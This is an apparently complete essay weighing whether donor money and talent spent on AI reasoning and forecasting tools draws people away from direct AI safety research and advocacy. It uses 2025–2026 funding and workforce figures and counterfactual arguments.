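Direct risk work has much more money than it had two years ago. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is about ten times what its Forecasting Fund reportedly gave in all of 2025.

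Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Their giving adds up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to each other. These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Nobody seems to have published a total for funding of AI reasoning tools, but the known grants are small. FLF awarded a little over $200,000 in its competition. The Cosmos Institute and FIRE, a free-speech group, gave a second batch of 24 builders between $1,000 and $10,000 each, or at most $240,000 in total. Manifund records that the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, agreed to give $275,000 to the prediction market Manifold. That is about 0.6% of the $45 million the fund expects to grant in its first round.

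The total depends on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than all of these awards combined. Epoch AI publishes data and tests that help people judge how fast AI is advancing. Forecasting tools serve much the same purpose, but Coefficient Giving counts the grant as AI safety work. A critic who calls better judgement a distraction would have to object to this grant too.

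Direct work on AI risk may be short of people rather than money, since Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. If so, alignment research loses more when a good researcher leaves to build a forecasting system than when a donor spends a million dollars on one. Advocacy is less limited by a shortage of people, because a campaign for a safety law can hire lobbyists and buy advertising from existing firms. A donor who thinks advocacy is the best use of money therefore has more reason to worry about grants for software than a donor who mainly funds research.

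Grantmakers' time is scarce as well. Coefficient Giving has described staff time as the main limit on how much good it can do. A grantmaker who spends a week assessing a deliberation tool has one less week to assess alignment teams, and budgets don't show that loss. But a good research assistant could save grantmakers some of that time. FLF expects to use the tools from its competition to set its own priorities, and thinks they could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. If better analysis made a billion dollars of grants 1% more effective, it would be worth as much as another $10 million.

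A business selling reasoning tools can even add to the money for direct risk work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Elicit, is one of the six funders that Lightcone Commons names for its first round. The original announcement gave his contribution as about $100,000, which is a small sum.

### What the builders would do instead

In 2025, about 620 people worked full time at organisations doing technical AI safety research, according to rough estimates. About 490 others worked on governance, policy research, advocacy and other non-technical jobs, including 79 at nine organisations classed as advocacy groups. The technical figure is probably too low, because it misses many academics and Chinese researchers. The non-technical figure may be too high, because some of the institutes it includes spend much of their time on other AI questions. The field has probably grown since, because it has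 much more money.

No comparable count exists for reasoning tools. The 2025 figures include a few organisations close to the area, such as the Cosmos Institute with about five people, but not Elicit, Metaculus or the Forecasting Research Institute. No one seems to have published a survey of what the builders would otherwise be doing, so both sides of the argument are guessing at the displaced share in the formula.

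The sums funders offer suggest that this work draws few people away from other jobs. A Cosmos Institute grant of $10,000 might pay for a prototype, but few people would leave a job for it. The second batch of winners included former Google researchers, computer science professors and a student "study influencer". Most of them were probably not about to join an alignment team. The 2026 Metaculus contest, with $50,000 in prizes, probably persuaded few competitors to give up a salary.

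FLF's fellowship could displace more. It offered stipends equivalent to about $108,000 to $217,000 a year and access to a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are based. At that rate, someone could reasonably choose the fellowship over a job in alignment. Several of the projects have continued, so the fellowship seems to have drawn some people into this work for longer than a summer, but that doesn't show what work they left.

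FLF could measure this displacement fairly easily by asking applicants what they will do if it turns them down, then checking a year later what they did. The most useful comparison would be between people it narrowly accepted and people it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar. If 40% of the rejected group went into direct risk work and only 10% of the accepted group did, the fellowship would have displaced direct work by about 30 people for every 100 it accepted. If the two figures were the same, the complaint about displacement would be wrong for this programme.

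### Will companies build the tools anyway?

AI companies already sell "deep research" features, in which a general model searches the web and writes a long report. They are spending billions on better reasoning, and traders and drug companies will pay for accurate answers. The objection is that good reasoning tools will therefore arrive without help from anyone who worries about catastrophe. Qureshi takes this seriously, and accepts that people usually have less counterfactual impact when they work on something the market already rewards.

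General models have not yet made specialized tools pointless. Elicit's agent beat Claude Opus 5 Max by about eight percentage points on pharmaceutical decisions, though Elicit designed the test. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everybody uses frontier models. This is partly to be expected, since little except scaffolding can separate bots that run on similar models. The finding doesn't show that a carefully scaffolded bot will still beat a plain model released a year later.

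FLF's competition set a more relevant test. Its *Judging Criteria* told judges to find out first what an ordinary deep research tool, or a careful investigation with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, could produce on the same question. An entry had to do "meaningfully better than that". FLF later awarded more than it had set aside, so its judges apparently thought several entries passed. This is some evidence that general tools still left room for improvement in the summer of 2026, though an outside panel would be more convincing because FLF wants the field to succeed.

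That room may not last. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Many scaffolds get better answers by running models many times, on smaller questions or as a group. If a good answer takes $130 of computation and costs fall at that rate, the same answer will cost $10 after a year and less than $1 after two. A builder whose main advantage is spending more on each answer will quickly lose most of that advantage.

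Writing the software also takes less labour than it used to. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* says that people with good ideas can now build significant products at hackathons, where teams typically work for a day or two. This strengthens the objection, because a company or a hobbyist can copy the product just as easily, which makes it harder to argue that any single tool is important. But the work also displaces much less. Ten people who spend a year on a tool use about 520 weeks of labour, while three people who build it in a week use three. Even if all of them would otherwise have done alignment research, the loss is less than a hundredth of what it was.

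### What a few months are worth

Qureshi first replies that working on the tools may bring them sooner, and that a small difference in timing could matter a great deal. If people wait for good decision-making tools, they may get them only after AI can do most human work. Qureshi compares this to the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

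The comparison illustrates that a technology can go years without being put to a particular use, until somebody urgently wants that use. Governments may not urgently want a tool for checking compliance with an AI agreement until they are already negotiating such an agreement. The comparison is imperfect because a COVID-19 vaccine could not exist before the disease did, and much of the delay afterwards went into trials and manufacturing, which software mostly avoids.

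The value of a head start depends on when the important decisions come. Suppose a charity can finish a tool now and a company would release an equally good one in four months. If the decision the tool could improve is equally likely to come at any time in the next two years, there is a one-in-six chance (4/24) that it comes while only the charity's tool exists. This is the formula's chance that nobody else supplies the tool in time. With the other numbers from the first example, the net value is about −0.03. If the decision will come within one year, the chance doubles to one in three and the net value is about +0.13.

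So someone who expects dangerous AI soon should value a given head start more. But they should also value direct risk work more, because alignment research and advocacy have less time left too. In the example, the shorter deadline raised only the value of the tool. If it also raised the value of the direct work from 0.8 to 1.33, the project would be no better than doing nothing.

A tool that a company overtakes may still have helped. Qureshi suggests that an early project can attract investment or produce knowledge that brings later tools forward. Forethought describes the opposite possibility, that the market offsets what a charity does. For example, a start-up about to build a forecaster for energy traders might see a free one and decide to build something else. The traders would get their forecaster slightly earlier, but after a year or two the market would be roughly where it would have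 been anyway.

### Where the market leaves gaps

Qureshi's other reply is that some useful tools have few paying customers. Traders will pay for price forecasts, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict events that nobody can trade on, or to build sophisticated tools for reasoning about ethics. The people who would benefit most from a warning about AI catastrophe include those not yet born, who can't pay for it.

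The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 illustrates such a gap. In early 2024, two people held a $100,000 debate with over 15 hours of structured argument, and both judges decided the virus came from an animal, not a laboratory. FLF notes that six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. Anyone who wants to know why they differ so much still has to work through videos, judgments and long comment threads. A shared map of the argument, which other people could check and extend, would help many readers a little, but few of them would pay for it. According to FLF, existing AI tools mostly produce notes that suit one investigator and don't hold up well under hostile scrutiny.

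In the 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden prefers projects that scale with computing power because of the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' observation that such methods tend to beat those that build in human expertise. Writing out the steps for making a forecast by hand is therefore a poor use of effort, because a later model will probably work out better steps by itself. Finnveden would also avoid work that companies already have huge incentives to do, such as teaching AI agents to work on longer tasks or to use ordinary websites.

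One project that passes both tests is finding out exactly when each piece of text on the internet was written. Developers who want to test a model on past events must make sure that it hasn't seen the outcome, which is hard partly because newspapers may update old articles in ways that reveal what happened next. Finnveden would also like researchers to find out whether models learn well from text in chronological order. Training this way would produce versions of the same model that know about history up to different dates. A company has to choose the order before an expensive training run begins, so small trials now might make possible a method that it couldn't quickly develop later, even with plenty of money.

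Forethought also recommends work that AI will be slow to automate, such as collecting human judgements, and warns against improvements that suit only one model. Builders of automatic translation faced this problem when deep learning replaced their earlier systems. Finnveden thinks even a short-lived project can have lasting value, because the people who worked on it will be better at improving the next model.

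### When anyone can build the tool

Some supporters of AI for epistemics now expect that, as AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong reasoning tool quickly. They think the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools, and making sure the tools lead to the truth on questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

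People tend to use tools they trust, and to trust tools that many others use. A mediocre AI adviser that reaches millions of people first could therefore keep them after better ones appear, especially if its maker has trained it to recommend itself. If so, a charity might do more good by testing the popular advisers and publishing the results than by building another one. Testing is usually cheaper than building, and the makers of a product have little reason to pay somebody to expose its faults. So other people are probably less likely to do this testing in time than to build the tools.

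But getting people to use the tools probably displaces more, too. Persuading a ministry to rely on a forecasting system takes someone who knows officials, understands AI and can explain why a warning deserves attention. That person could also brief the ministry about extinction risk, and advocates are already scarce compared with researchers. A programmer who builds a forecasting system may have no equally useful job in advocacy. So if the field follows its own advice and shifts from building tools to getting them used, it will compete more directly with the work its critics prefer.

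### An objection that leaves motives out

The built-anyway objection doesn't depend on why people chose the work, and the formula has no term for comfort. This makes the objection easier to discuss, because a builder can accept it without admitting to self-deception. It is also easier to test. Researchers could find out when an ordinary commercial model first matched each reasoning tool that safety donors funded in 2024 and 2025, though no such study seems to exist. If the tools were typically three weeks ahead, donors should fund very different projects. If many still had no commercial equivalent after two years, the objection would be much weaker, although researchers would also have to check whether anybody needed those tools.

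### A field of a few hundred people

80,000 Hours wants perhaps a few hundred more people to enter the field, almost as an experiment. If the early work goes well, they could prepare the field for more people to join. Zershaaneh Qureshi thinks these first entrants should be unusually thoughtful and entrepreneurial, and should favour tools that the market neglects, that do little to speed up dangerous AI and that are hard to misuse. Qureshi can't recommend the work as widely as more mature areas, which have better-tested routes to impact. In a forum post announcing the article, Qureshi added that readers "might be able to do even more good" in one of the organisation's top priority areas.

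People who would be excellent at alignment research should do that, and people better suited to designing software for officials should consider building reasoning tools. Someone who follows this advice takes little away from alignment research, so the charge that the tools are a comfortable substitute for reducing catastrophic risk has little force against a field that recruits this way.

Three hundred people building AI reasoning tools would equal more than a quarter of the roughly 1,100 who worked at AI safety organisations in 2025. If half of them came from direct risk work, or would have gone into it, that work would lose the equivalent of about 14% of the 2025 workforce. Losing these people would matter more than losing the grant money.

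How much risk work a tools project displaces depends as much on whom it hires as on how many. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for ambitious new AI safety organisations, with a funding range of $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund's bulletin. The project is looking for people who can start something from nothing and judge what is worth doing, and 80,000 Hours describes the ideal builder of reasoning tools in the same way. Engineers, designers and product managers are easier to find outside AI safety. A tools project that takes one gifted founder from direct risk work could therefore displace more of that work than a project that hires twenty programmers from ordinary software companies.

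*AI Tools for Existential Security* supports expansion more strongly, and Qureshi concedes that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the area. The paper suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should speed up protective AI applications. Applied only to the 2025 AI safety workforce, that would be some 330 people, close to Qureshi's few hundred. The 30% includes people who automate alignment research, which is direct risk work by any definition. But displacement is much harder to avoid under this proposal, because it moves people who already work on AI risk, while Qureshi's could draw on people who never have.

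The same authors think it might be reasonable for more than half the community to move to reasoning tools eventually, but some of those people would have to leave alignment, governance or advocacy. Justifying that would require good evidence that the tools change important decisions and that companies won't supply them in time. A few dozen people recruited from outside the field can reasonably start without that evidence, because finding it would be part of their job.
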